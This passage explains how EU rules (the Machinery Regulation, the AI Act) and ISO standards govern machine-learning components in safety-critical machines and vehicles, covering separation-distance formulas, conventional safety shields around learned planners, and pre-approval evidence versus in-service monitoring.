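Factory robots and other machines come under different laws from road vehicles. The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. But an independent body, called a notified body, must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such a system built in.

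A learned camera system that stops a saw when it sees a hand therefore needs outside assessment. A network that only chooses how a robot arm moves, while a conventional system stops the arm when someone comes too close, should not need assessment on this ground, because the network performs no safety function. This difference gives manufacturers a strong reason to build hybrids. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that learned before sale and no longer changes, so a cautious manufacturer would assume it does.

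For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work autonomously, the regulation adds three demands:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to use the data to show compliance for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

A shield is a natural way to meet the demand about task and space. For robots that work beside people, ISO/TS 15066 gives a rule for the minimum distance, which in simplified form is

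*d* = *v*ₚ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *s* + *m*,

where *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's, *t*ᵣ the reaction time, *t*ₛ the stopping time, *s* the robot's stopping distance and *m* a margin for measurement errors. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops within another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the distance is 1.09 metres. At half the speed, with half the stopping time and a quarter of the stopping distance, it falls to about 0.69 metres. A learned planner can use this to keep working near people by slowing down, and the safety system enforces the distance whatever the planner does.

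The AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under laws such as the machinery rules. The provider has to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. For AI in such products, the Act set a starting date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so anyone planning a launch between those dates should check the amended text. For road vehicles, as for aircraft, the Act works indirectly, through future vehicle rules.

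The Act's definition of a safety component is wider than the machinery test. It includes a part whose failure endangers people, even if that part performs no safety function. A planner behind a reliable shield arguably falls outside the definition, since its failure alone would not endanger anyone, but the manufacturer would have to show that the shield catches the planner's errors.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, offers guidance on this arrangement but sets no requirements. It describes methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. Its planned successor, a technical specification numbered TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a new project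 in May 2024, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance. Only a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal creates a legal presumption that a machine complies with EU law, so a technical specification doesn't do so by itself.

### Proof before use or monitoring during use

Aviation authorities expect developers to show that software behaves correctly before it is used on passenger flights. Airlines report incidents afterwards, but a developer can't make up for missing evidence by promising future reports. The UN regulation for vehicles also requires a safety case before approval, but it uses monitoring after approval to keep testing that case. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* says this monitoring should give early warning if a vehicle responds differently from the system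 that passed the assessment, for instance after a software update.

The United States relies most on monitoring. NHTSA has asked to renew its incident-reporting requirements in a streamlined form for three years. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and management systems, and will take comments until July 2027.

Monitoring takes a long time to provide evidence about rare events. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to operate for 30 million hours without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it meets the EU's indicative target.

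Regulators therefore want to count near misses too. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. This measure is useful for spotting trends across a fleet, but most individual alarms would be false because normal driving is far more common than crashes. Automated cars may also crash in different ways from the human drivers in the recordings.

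In practice, the two approaches differ most in how they handle updates. The Netherlands has proposed an audited AI management system for vehicles that would remove the need to reapprove each model update. For a hybrid system, an authority could accept this for the planner but still require a new assessment whenever the manufacturer changes the checker, its sensors or the limits it enforces.
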